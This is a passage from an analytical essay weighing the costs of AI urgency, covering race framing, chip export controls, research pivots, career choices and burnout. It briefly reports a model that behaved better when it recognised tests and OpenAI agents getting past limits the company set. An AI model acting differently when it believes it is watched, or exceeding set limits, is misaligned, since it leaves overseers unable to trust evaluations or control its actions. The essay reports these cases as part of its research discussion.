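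These sources come from an overlapping group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who worried in 2023 about crying wolf, also co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based its article, and two of Rendall's co-authors wrote *Against racing to AGI*. Chan's testimony is a useful check because it comes from outside this group.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the narrative of a race from an actual race and warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as competition between research groups for scarce talent and China's announcement of its AI ambitions. They also asked researchers to find ways of describing AI that encourage cooperation.

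If China is not racing, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. In June 2026, a group of British experts warned in a set of essays that the race framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. So far there is little evidence that this has happened. The most concrete example comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for a conference when the AI Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

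Racing can also help the rival directly. Critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that it gets competition in AI backwards, because others rapidly copy whatever the leader learns. If they are right, an American company that rushes to stay ahead of China also speeds up China's progress.

### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are a good example because their value depends heavily on when AI arrives.

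The US controls on chip exports to China had ordinary military motives, and they came a month before ChatGPT and the surge of interest in AGI that followed. But the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to concern that an authoritarian China might reach AGI first, and The Wire China says they were "reportedly" motivated in part by the wish to secure a lead in AGI. Ord writes that when the White House drafted the controls, it considered the danger that they would help China's chip industry, but was focused on shorter timelines.

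Learning to make chips takes a long time. If AI arrives within a few years of the export controls, China won't have time to replace the chips it can't buy, and American companies will keep their advantage through the period that matters. But by 2035, Ord points out, Chinese firms would have had 13 years to get good at making their own, with a strong incentive to do so and a captive market. Suppose the controls put America two years further ahead than it would otherwise have been, and Chinese progress in chip-making reduces that gain by three months each year. The gain would be gone by 2030, and by 2035 America would be 15 months worse off than if it had never imposed the controls.

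The real numbers could be very different, but they matter less than comparing against the right baseline, which is the industry China would have built anyway. Beijing wanted its own chips before 2022, so new Chinese factories alone do not show that the controls backfired. The factories would have to be better, or built earlier, than they would have been without the controls.

There is decent evidence that the chip controls hurt Chinese developers in the short run. At a Johns Hopkins University debate covered by IT Brief, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He had a reason to complain about the ban because he wanted more chips, but his company also had an interest in looking unstoppable. Gorman also argued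 that the United States has a large advantage in computing power. Chips cannot explain the whole gap, however, because Chinese developers also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The evidence for the opposite effect concerns engineering skill more than chip manufacturing. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that Chinese models matched the Western frontier during 2024. Chan attributes the industry's attention to efficiency partly to its constraints, which suggests that a shortage of chips taught Chinese engineers to do more with fewer, a skill that would outlast the shortage. But good models don't show that China can make good chips, and Gorman could point out that DeepSeek still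 depended heavily on imported hardware. The claim that the controls will give China a better chip industry than it would otherwise have had is still a prediction.

Export policy has also changed too often for a clean test of its effects. In August 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to design its own. Nvidia, which wants the sales, agrees with him, while Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. If the sales continue, they will weaken both America's lead in AI and China's incentive to design its own chips.

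The controls also do political harm, even before Chinese factories catch up. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American measures push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. Ord notes that by 2035 an invasion of Taiwan might have cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Some American experts described a smaller harm, saying the controls had made it harder to work with China on AI governance. If AI arrives late, that cooperation will be needed for longer, though there will also be more time to repair it.

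The controls seem reasonable for someone who expects AI by 2030 and doubtful for someone who shares Ord's median estimate of 2038. Even if their designers judged the odds correctly, the controls could still be a regretful choice in Clark's sense.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Urgency can also lead people to call for a slowdown. In the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026, for example, employees of AI companies asked Washington for tools to slow development. In September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies over the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators on its own and that Altman had promised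 to do the same.

Both men had argued for hurrying because of the danger of an authoritarian victory. They still believed AI was close, but they now drew a different conclusion from it. This supports the researcher's finding that people who take short timelines seriously usually come to care about the risk.

OpenAI's training pauses are weaker evidence. The company paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training and much other work with its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents got past limits the company had set for them. A company might well pause after such incidents whatever it believed about when AI would arrive.

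The White House drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's declaration, reported in mid-September, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Zuckerberg had written in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But Axios reported that Washington and Beijing had agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, so talk of a race at home had not ruled out diplomacy.

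Whether talk of imminent AI leads people to race or to hold back may depend on what they hear about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can race forever only when the risk of disaster is low. An investor or minister who hears that AI is near and immensely powerful, but not that it might be uncontrollable, is in the same position as those firms, because the risk seems low to them. One participant in the discussion about timelines wanted campaigners to concentrate on how to handle a dangerous technology, and thought its exact date hardly mattered. Another replied that dates are useful because a specific forecast can rouse people who see AI's arrival as vaguely inevitable and think nothing can be done.

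The 2026 calls to slow AI development, like the renewed attention to warnings, followed incidents that might not happen if AI arrives late. Without those incidents, more investors and officials would hear only about AI's potential rewards.

### How a late arrival becomes an early one

A race to build AI can make it arrive sooner, unlike lost credibility, neglected training and burnout, which do harm if AI is late but don't change when it arrives. The payoff model therefore needed a separate term for actions that change the arrival date. People who would have had 15 years to prepare might get eight, and developers would be less careful.

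Suppose that AI needs a fixed total of research effort, and that race talk raises the effort made each year by 10%. AI that would have taken 20 years then takes about 18, and AI that would have taken two years arrives about two months sooner. The same increase therefore removes far more preparation time if AI is a long way off. But 10% is not enough to turn a late arrival into an early one. To bring AI forward from 12 years away to five, developers would have to make 2.4 times as much effort every year, and more if some steps can't be hurried. A government crash programme might cause an increase that large, but a single essay won't.

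Hype can also slow AI progress. If investors expect transformative AI by 2028 and it does not arrive, they may withdraw their money, as funders did in the slumps of the 1970s and late 1980s. The rush would then have brought some progress forward and delayed some, and the net effect on an arrival date in the 2040s could be close to zero. A race between governments would probably be harder to stop, since neither side can be sure that the other has given up.

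The claim that warnings about imminent AI sped up the race is still mostly conjecture. Investors and companies had strong commercial motives, and US officials worried about China before they worried about AGI. The best evidence that the warnings had an influence is that belief in short timelines spread among Biden's officials, who made decisions that companies and foreign governments had to respond to. A careful guess is that people worried about AI risk have sped up the race a little and perhaps added rather more to its hostility.

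Even a large effect would be easy to miss. People notice when a forecast fails and can ask the forecaster to explain. But if a forecast of early AI helps start a race that brings AI early, the forecaster will seem to have been right.

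## What research and training does urgency crowd out?

Urgency can also do harm, apart from any race, by discouraging research and training that take many years. Someone who expects AI in two years has little reason to begin a doctorate or spend a decade on a hard theoretical question. If AI then takes twenty years, the field will have fewer trained people and a weaker grasp of the problem than it could have had.

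In the payoff model, most of this loss is opportunity cost, the gap of 0.7 between what patient work and urgent work achieve if AI arrives late. Counting it again as direct harm would be a mistake. The 0.7 is illustrative, and the real gap depends on how much slow work people give up and how much that work would have been worth.

### Work that takes years

Some work is *serial*, meaning its steps must follow one another, so extra people or money can't shorten it much. Ord's Forethought essay lists kinds of work that pay off only after several years, including foundational research, doctorates, books, and new fields and organisations. In Forethought's essay on leverage, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor add outreach to students, support for junior politicians and safety research in China.

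| Work | Why it takes years |
|---|---|
| Foundational research | Each question depends on the answer to the one before, so nobody can start on the third until someone has settled the second |
| A doctorate | The student has to learn the field and find an open question before answering it, and a supervisor can take only a few students at once |
| A new research field | The founders train the first students, who later train the next ones |
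| A book | The author plans it, finds a publisher, writes it and waits for it to come out, and readers need another year or more to act on it |
| An institution | Officials come to rely on an organisation only after seeing it do good work for some time |
| Outreach to students | A 19-year-old has to graduate and gain experience before holding an influential post |
| A political career | A candidate usually needs a local or junior office before a powerful one |
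| Safety research in China | Chinese researchers have to build their own groups, train students and win their government's confidence |

Ord's evidence for the value of such work comes largely from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. It took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members. Ten years before he wrote the essay, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to start a field called "AI governance". Ord did not know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice. Both examples are successes that Ord is personally attached to. Many new organisations and fields fail, so the average slow project is worth much less than these two.

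MacAskill and Taylor think that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, AI safety work will be short of talent rather than money. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars with so little time to train new researchers. A movement that grows too fast may also lose what made it useful. One member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, guessed that its ideas could stay subtle if it grew by 30% a year, but not if it tripled every year. Subtle ideas spread mostly through long conversations, and each experienced member has time for only so many.

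### Research groups that changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, was for years one of the main organisations doing foundational work on AI safety. From 2013 it concentrated on "Agent Foundations", the mathematical study of how a reasoning system makes decisions, and from 2017 on a research programme that involved more engineering. In 2023 it switched its priorities to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update that it now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

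Timelines were part of the reason. MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. But in autumn 2023 its researchers' median forecast put AGI nine years away, and the mean was 14.6 years. Nine years is long enough to finish a doctorate and then do several years of research. A group with the same forecast that thought the problem was solvable could have carried on.

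MIRI's decision to scale back its alignment research had more to do with its own results than with short timelines. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI scaled back the research in late 2020 and 2021, according to its end-of-year report (MIRI, 2024). Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather people enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to their smarter successors, which is a reason to stop alignment research however soon AI arrives.

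The other reason was that politicians and the public had responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the chairman of a Senate forum on AI opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI's newsletter later gave the same two reasons, growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and growing hope of an international agreement.

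Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. A commenter objected more strongly, arguing that past failure was weak evidence that the alignment problem was too hard for humans. They estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to it, many of them starting from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein suddenly produced a theory that didn't need it.

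If that estimate is roughly right, the field can lose a large share of its foundational research when a single small organisation changes strategy. MIRI's budget was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, far less than AI companies spend. If its new strategy succeeded and governments agreed to halt AI development for decades, the old kind of research could become more valuable, because the field would have time for slow theoretical work and would need people who could do it.

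Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what an AI model does by examining its internal workings. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Instead, it would choose problems that bear directly on making AGI go well, and judge its methods by whether they succeed at measurable tasks on today's models.

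The team thought the strongest argument for the change was that the new approach seemed useful. It gave two other reasons for changing when it did. Models had become far more capable, so researchers could study worrying behaviour that earlier models had not shown, and progress towards complete reverse-engineering had been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler components in the hope that people can interpret each one. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

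At Anthropic, sparse autoencoders did not beat a much simpler method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted the difference, which made the model less likely to recognise a test. Its rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%.

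Nanda (2025), head of the DeepMind team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. He had doubts before the announcement, telling Wiblin in July 2025 that he had gone from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

The DeepMind team was unusually explicit about how timelines influenced its change of direction. It wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but says that this is "not just a point about AGI timelines", because it believes research that gets frequent feedback would progress faster even if AGI were 20 years away. It also gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years, which it considers the most important case to influence, and it admits that readers who are confident of very long timelines will not share all of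 its urgency. The team thinks either argument alone justifies some of the change, so a team with longer timelines would probably have made a milder version of it.

That version might have left more room for curiosity. The team now gives exploratory work about two weeks to show promise. Researchers who have found nothing they can test by then are supposed to try something else or deliberately decide to continue. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that this thinking steers people away from major discoveries, because nobody can predict what the most important ones will be good for. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years, and worried that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on a basic understanding of intelligence before learning what they would be missing.

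Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so people who think modest steps can reduce the risk should generally prefer them. The DeepMind team concedes that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks some researchers should keep exploring this way, but expects that too many already do because they enjoy it. If that is right, a shift towards shorter projects would correct an imbalance. But the team says it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

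The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the one case where the speed of AI progress was plainly the main reason for changing course. The programme develops mathematical tools for guaranteeing that an AI system will behave safely. ARIA (2025) reported in November that it was changing the programme's direction because AI had advanced faster than expected. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected.

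Yet ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes moving £18 million from adapting AI models to expanding the mathematical toolkit itself, which was not simply a move to shorter-term work. ARIA had concluded that it no longer needed to build specialised AI systems that could use its tools, and that better tools would help the next generation of AI in general. It also wanted to show what the tools could do for cybersecurity now, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. So people who expect fast progress may invest in general tools because they expect AI to use them.

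### The students who left

In the summer of 2025, the press reported on students who had left university because of AI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* describes one of them, Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. She told *Forbes* she was worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She took a job as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and did not plan to return to MIT.

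Adam Kaufman, who studied physics and computer science at Harvard, had left the previous autumn to work full-time at Redwood Research. He said he was worried about the risks. His reason differs slightly from Blair's, because a student could think AI is extremely dangerous and still expect to have time to graduate.

These two are the only students named in the coverage as having left. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, made the general argument that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college is a year taken from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away. Many other students were leaving at the time to join AI start-ups, but most of them were probably not motivated by fear of extinction.

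Two cases can't show that universities are losing the next generation of safety researchers, and neither student left the field. Both went to work on AI safety, so the field gained two junior staff at once and gave up whatever they would have learned by graduating. (They also took a personal risk, a separate matter from the effect on the field.)

Decisions not to start a doctorate are harder to see than decisions to leave one, because nobody counts people who never apply. The loss could therefore be much larger than the number of named students suggests. A campaigner for a pause in AI development wrote that people who came to her for career advice would say a doctorate was obviously ruled out. She had also seen people drop projects that might not reach full strength until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project that turned out to be worse. This evidence is one person's impression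 of people already drawn to her campaign.

### A book that might come too late

Ord's favourite example of slow work is writing a book. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, which is about existential risk, because he feared AGI might be too close. He is glad he wrote it, because people working on the largest risks keep telling him it inspired them. After it came out, he assumed there was no time for another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

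By his estimate, a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he sees only a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time. If a book does no good when AI comes first, its expected value is 80% of what it would be if he knew there was time. The risk of being too late is therefore a reason to abandon a book only if the next-best project is worth at least 80% as much as the book would be with enough time.

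Ord acknowledges that the sum leaves out the extra leverage of working while the field is small. Suppose the alternative is a quick project that finishes within a year and does three times as much good if AI is early as it does if AI is late. At Ord's odds, its expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4 times its value in the late case. To match that, the book has to do 1.4 ÷ 0.8, or 1.75, times as much good as the quick project would do in the late case.

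| Chance of AI within five years | Book's value left | How many times better the book must be | The same, if quick work counts triple when AI is early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 35% | 65% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 67% | 33% | 3 | 7 |

In Ord's experience, a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. If writing a book is four times better, it remains the best option at a 35% chance of early AI arrival, even when early-arrival scenarios count triple. With that weighting, it ties with the second-best option at 50% and is worse at 67%. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. By the same reasoning, it would remain the best much less often for someone who shares the AI Futures team's forecasts for 2027.

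The calculation slightly undervalues slow work because it treats anything unfinished as worthless. The campaigner for a pause made this objection about doctorates. A doctoral student has some authority, a flexible job with at least a modest income, and a campus full of potential recruits, and she organised students while at Harvard. She thinks people should add up a project's effects over its whole life instead of counting only what it achieves at the end. Ord's example of a book fits the all-or-nothing assumption fairly well, because a book has less value before publication than a doctorate has before graduation.

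### A master's degree

In an essay for Multiplier, Trevor Levin worked through an example of a shorter investment with a smaller reward. A student is considering a master's degree in public policy that would last from January 2027 to December 2028. After graduating, she would be 40% more effective each year through 2036 than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. The benefit would then end, because the rest of her career would matter more to employers.

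The crudest way to decide is to assume a single arrival date. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. The degree makes her 1.4 times as effective, so she would get the same amount done either way.

Levin prefers to ask when the important decisions about AI will be made. Some will come before the first dangerous system and others, such as how to use AI to improve civilisation, will come after it, so the decisions are spread over a longer period than AI's arrival. He uses rough weights that Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% for 2029 to 2032, 20% for 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. Greenblatt expects the technology itself to come earlier, with a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by March 2031.

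We can compare the two choices by multiplying each period's weight by how effective the student would be in it. She does no policy work while she is studying. The period after 2036 is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Period | Weight | Job now | Degree first | Job now, early work counted triple | Degree first, early work counted triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
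| 2029–2032 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | | 60 | 63 | 90 | 63 |

Before adjusting for leverage, Levin scores the degree at 63 and the job at 60. He then counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, and later work a third as heavily. With those weights, the job scores 90 and the degree 63. He compares taking the job to arriving at a fire immediately with a weaker hose.

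A multiplier much smaller than three would change the answer. The degree gains 40% of the 45 points in the middle two periods, which is 18, and loses the 15 points before 2029. The two choices are therefore equal if early work counts 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2, times as much as later work. Even if early work counted no more than later work, the degree would lose its advantage if the share before 2029 rose from 15% to about 17.5% and the other shares shrank in proportion.

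So this degree is a close call, and modest urgency is enough to make it the wrong choice. If early work counts triple, two years of preparation must at least double the student's effectiveness from 2029 to 2036 to be worthwhile, and a 40% boost is far below that. But bigger gains may be possible. In an online discussion of timelines, a careers adviser suggested that investing in skills, organisations or a movement can give people about ten times the influence, which would easily meet the threshold. The calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against ordinary credentials than against founding a field, provided the founder has a fair chance of success.

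Levin says his multipliers may be totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving. His conclusion matches his own choice, since he is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and probably won't return. He does not claim that nobody should do a master's.

He also thinks a master's degree is easier to defend than research aimed at a late arrival. A graduate can work on whatever AI turns out to look like, but a researcher preparing for 2040 has to guess what technology people will be using. Some questions depend less on that guess. If AGI may differ greatly from current language models, the DeepMind team suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years across different designs, such as how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

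### Small differences in growth

Training people produces a benefit that grows over time, because some students go on to train others. A small change in a field's growth rate therefore matters little if AI arrives soon but a great deal if it arrives late.

Suppose the AI safety field grows by 20% a year if its experienced members spend time on teaching and outreach, and by 15% if urgent projects take up that time.

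| Years from now | Size at 20% a year | Size at 15% a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 19% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 35% |
| 20 | 38 | 16 | 57% |

If AI comes in two years, the urgent projects will have left the field with 8% fewer people than it would have had, which is a reasonable trade for two years of extra work. The shortfall grows to a third if AI takes ten years to arrive.

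The length of the emergency matters as much as its size. If the field sprints for two years and then returns to 20% growth, it will be 8% smaller in year ten than if it had never sprinted. The 35% shortfall requires ten years at the lower rate. That could happen if people always believe that AI is about two years away, because each year they will postpone teaching for reasons that look good at the time.

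MacAskill and Taylor say effective altruism has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, a range that includes both rates. Over ten years, a group growing at 10% a year becomes 2.6 times larger, and one growing at 25% becomes 9.3 times larger. They think it is "not implausible" that such growth could last another 10 or 20 years, and they count money and knowledge as well as people among the things that compound. They also warn that movements can fizzle out, lose their resources or drift away from their values. Twenty years at 25% would make a movement 87 times larger, and few movements grow nearly that much.

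The historical range shows that the growth rates in the example are realistic, but it isn't evidence that urgency lowers growth by five percentage points. Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be smaller. If urgency cut growth from 20% to 19%, the field would be only 8% smaller after ten years. Urgency could even raise growth, because people are more willing to join a cause when they think it matters this year.

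A field that is a third smaller may lose less than a third of its output, because later researchers add less than the first ones. If output rises with the square root of a field's size, a 35% shortfall in people reduces output by about 19%. That is still a sizeable loss, and it falls in the late case, where the patient worker was supposed to have the advantage. It would push the opportunity cost of urgency above the payoff model's 0.7 if that figure had counted only one year's work and not the people whom that work would have trained.

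### Does urgent work train people too?

The strongest counterargument is that people learn by doing urgent work, and that the community of researchers it builds will still exist if AI comes late. Kaufman may learn more about AI safety in two years at Redwood than in two years of undergraduate lectures. Similarly, the DeepMind team advises researchers in its field to switch to focused projects if their open-ended exploration keeps failing, partly because the skills they gain will make later exploration more productive.

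Urgent work can make up for some of the research and training it crowds out, depending on what it teaches. A researcher who spends three years testing current models learns to design experiments and to distrust convenient results, and both skills will be useful in 2040. But they may learn nothing about decision theory, and what they learn about the details of today's models may be obsolete by then. Urgent projects also often hire people who are already skilled, because there is no time to teach beginners. An urgent project in a Californian laboratory does little for safety research in China or outreach to students, however many researchers it trains.

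DeepMind's pragmatic projects, in turn, rely on tools and habits that its researchers acquired while pursuing complete reverse-engineering. The team reports that these transfer well to more practical problems. It could change course quickly because of several years of slower work, even though that work had mostly missed its original aim. If every new researcher starts with two-week projects, the field may have less of that expertise in ten years.

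The people who make these calculations disagree about whether the field has the wrong balance between work for short and long timelines. Ord thinks the community probably underrates work that needs five or more years to pay off, and that its members hear many more pleas for work suited to very short timelines than for work suited to long ones. Levin is "not sure" that the field's allocation is far from what his leverage-adjusted weights imply. Those weights are 44% for the period before 2029, 24% for 2029 to 2032, 19% for 2033 to 2036 and 13% for later years.

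Even these weights, which seem to favor urgent work, put 56% of the total after 2028. A project that starts now and takes five or more years will mostly pay off after 2032. That period gets 32% of the total weight with Levin's leverage multipliers and 60% without them. So if people divide their effort roughly in proportion to importance, slow projects should get between about a third and three-fifths of it, depending on how much extra leverage one believes early work has.

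No published count shows where the field's actual share falls, so Ord and Levin are both relying on impressions. A useful count would include the doctorates, books and student programmes that people considered but decided against, which leave almost no record. A funder could learn some of this with little effort by asking applicants what they would have done if they had expected AI to arrive ten years later.

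## Does urgency burn people out?

A field can do slow work only if its people keep working until it pays off. Burnout is exhaustion or lost motivation, usually after prolonged stress, that leaves people unable to work as they used to. Someone who works as hard as they can because they expect AI in three years, then burns out in the fourth, won't be there to help if it arrives in the tenth.

A deadline that keeps moving is especially tiring. In the nine months after April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI went from about three years away to almost five. A reader who had paced themselves by the first forecast would have worked for nine months and found the predicted date further away than when they started. During 2026 the dates moved closer again.

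One participant in an online discussion of burnout pointed out that fear evolved for dangers that lasted days at most, after which people were either dead or recovering. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, spoke to a couple of therapists whose clients mostly work on existential risks. They described a low-grade state of emergency that never switches off and makes people check the news compulsively. Later, this often becomes a cycle of frantic work and collapse.

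Checking AI news can keep people alarmed. The self-improvement writer Spencer Greenberg has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if they look doubtful. So he never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe for people who check the weather obsessively. Someone who reads every post about AI progress may similarly come to feel that their vigilance is preventing disaster. The comparison is imperfect because AI may really be dangerous, but reading about it doesn't make it safer.

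People who work on AI risk also rarely see the risk fall. A nurse can see a patient recover, but a researcher who publishes a good safety paper will probably read about a more capable model the same week. One person told Greenberg that because the need is effectively unlimited, the feeling of "I did enough today" almost never comes.

The last part of the mechanism is postponed rest. Skipping holidays and seeing less of friends seems like a small sacrifice to someone who expects everything to be settled in three years. When the date moves later, they have already made that sacrifice and are asked to make it again.

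### A burning house and a sinking one

Valentine, a long-standing member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued in June 2025 that urgency can burn people out. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he wrote that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, because they have to act at once. It makes much less sense if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. The occupants are in just as much danger, but nobody can stay in fight or flight for that long, so they will end up exhausted and scared while the house keeps sinking.

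Valentine thought the AI risk community had used the burning-house strategy for about twenty years, with ambiguous results. He had also seen fear make people treat others worse, including by deceiving them about what projects were for, and he admitted that he had not always behaved well himself. If he is right, fear harms colleagues and newcomers as well as the frightened person.

He compared the way people talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. To check whether the alarm was looping too, he proposed taking stock in January 2028, 31 months after he wrote. He likened this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls to a set level. If the situation then felt basically as it had in 2025, he said, people should pause and reconsider their focus on doom, but he was not asking anyone to stop before then.

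His explanation for the alarm is more speculative. He suspected that some people project an old emotional pain onto the world and then need the danger to be existential. He conceded that he was not sure of this and that it would be hard to disprove. His case for a review date does not depend on it.

The first person to reply said that Valentine had picked the wrong year in 2028. Most people they knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so perhaps 80% of the forecasts on record would still stand after an uneventful 2028. Another participant expected growth in computing power to slow substantially around 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived by then. They thought 2032 or 2034 was a more sensible date, but doubted that a fixed date was much use. Valentine said he hadn't known that so many forecasts were for later years, because almost everything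 he heard was about the next few. He also worried that people who waited a decade to reconsider would suffer needlessly and then find a new reason not to reconsider.

Both sides could be right. Forecasters mostly expected later dates, but the earliest dates got most of the attention, and people can only be frightened by forecasts they hear about. Valentine had also wondered whether AI 2027 used an early date to scare readers. One of its authors answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

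The objection about dates has since weakened. In November 2026 the AI Futures team expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, so a review in January 2028 would be almost perfectly timed to test that forecast. But Valentine's condition was that things should feel much as they did in 2025, and that already looks unlikely. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that more has changed than how people feel.

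### Three years at a time

The campaigner for a pause in AI development who defended doctorates has described something close to what Valentine fears happening among her own volunteers. She suspects that many people repeat to themselves, as a mantra, that after three years "we either succeed or I die". Some become so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying.

In her experience, the urgency doesn't produce urgent work. Volunteers grow frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a video that might go viral, and they move from one quick project to the next. When she defends a strategy that takes three to six years longer and does some good along the way, they tell her she isn't taking the problem seriously. She wants people to prepare for a long war and live good lives while they fight it.

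A reader asked whether she was giving up on the scenarios in which AI arrives soonest. She replied by asking whether the people the reader meant were working on those scenarios or just panicking. Her answer is fair about panicked volunteers, but it doesn't cover an engineer with a well-chosen two-year project. She also has an interest in the dispute, because she needs volunteers who will stay.

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Anna Salamon's first principle is that the right response depends on how much time you have. Someone with five hours to fix a problem may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year should go to bed. Skipping meals, running up debts and calling in favours also borrow from the future, and can't be kept up indefinitely.

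Her second principle is that sacrifice makes sense only when people know what to do. A homeowner who will lose the house unless they pay the mortgage may be right to work long hours at a mind-numbing job, because they know the money will save the house. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem is better off keeping their health, curiosity and friendships, since they can't tell which abilities they will need.

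Salamon thought the period of highest risk might be a couple of years away or more than thirty, but her case rested more on the second principle. She thought nobody had an accurate map of how to make AI safe. Most people burning themselves out, for example in more or less random machine-learning internships taken because of AI risk, might therefore do at least as much good by building general abilities instead, even over five years. If she was right, their urgency was a mistake even if AI came early.

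She made an exception for people with a better plan than most, though she had doubts even there. She was writing in July 2022, before ChatGPT. Researchers now have more concrete tasks, such as testing whether models can hack or deceive, so her principle probably permits more sacrifice today. It still offers little support to someone who feels desperate and has no particular task.

An emergency can also be attractive. One reader of the post noticed being drawn to situations where every move is forced, because they remove the awkwardness of choosing. Someone like that may cling to a short timeline when the evidence for it weakens.

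### Pensions and children

Some people have changed their private lives because they expect AI soon. Soares, the president of MIRI, told Wong in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the slightly different reason that he expects everything to be automated before he could draw on the money, if humanity survives at all.

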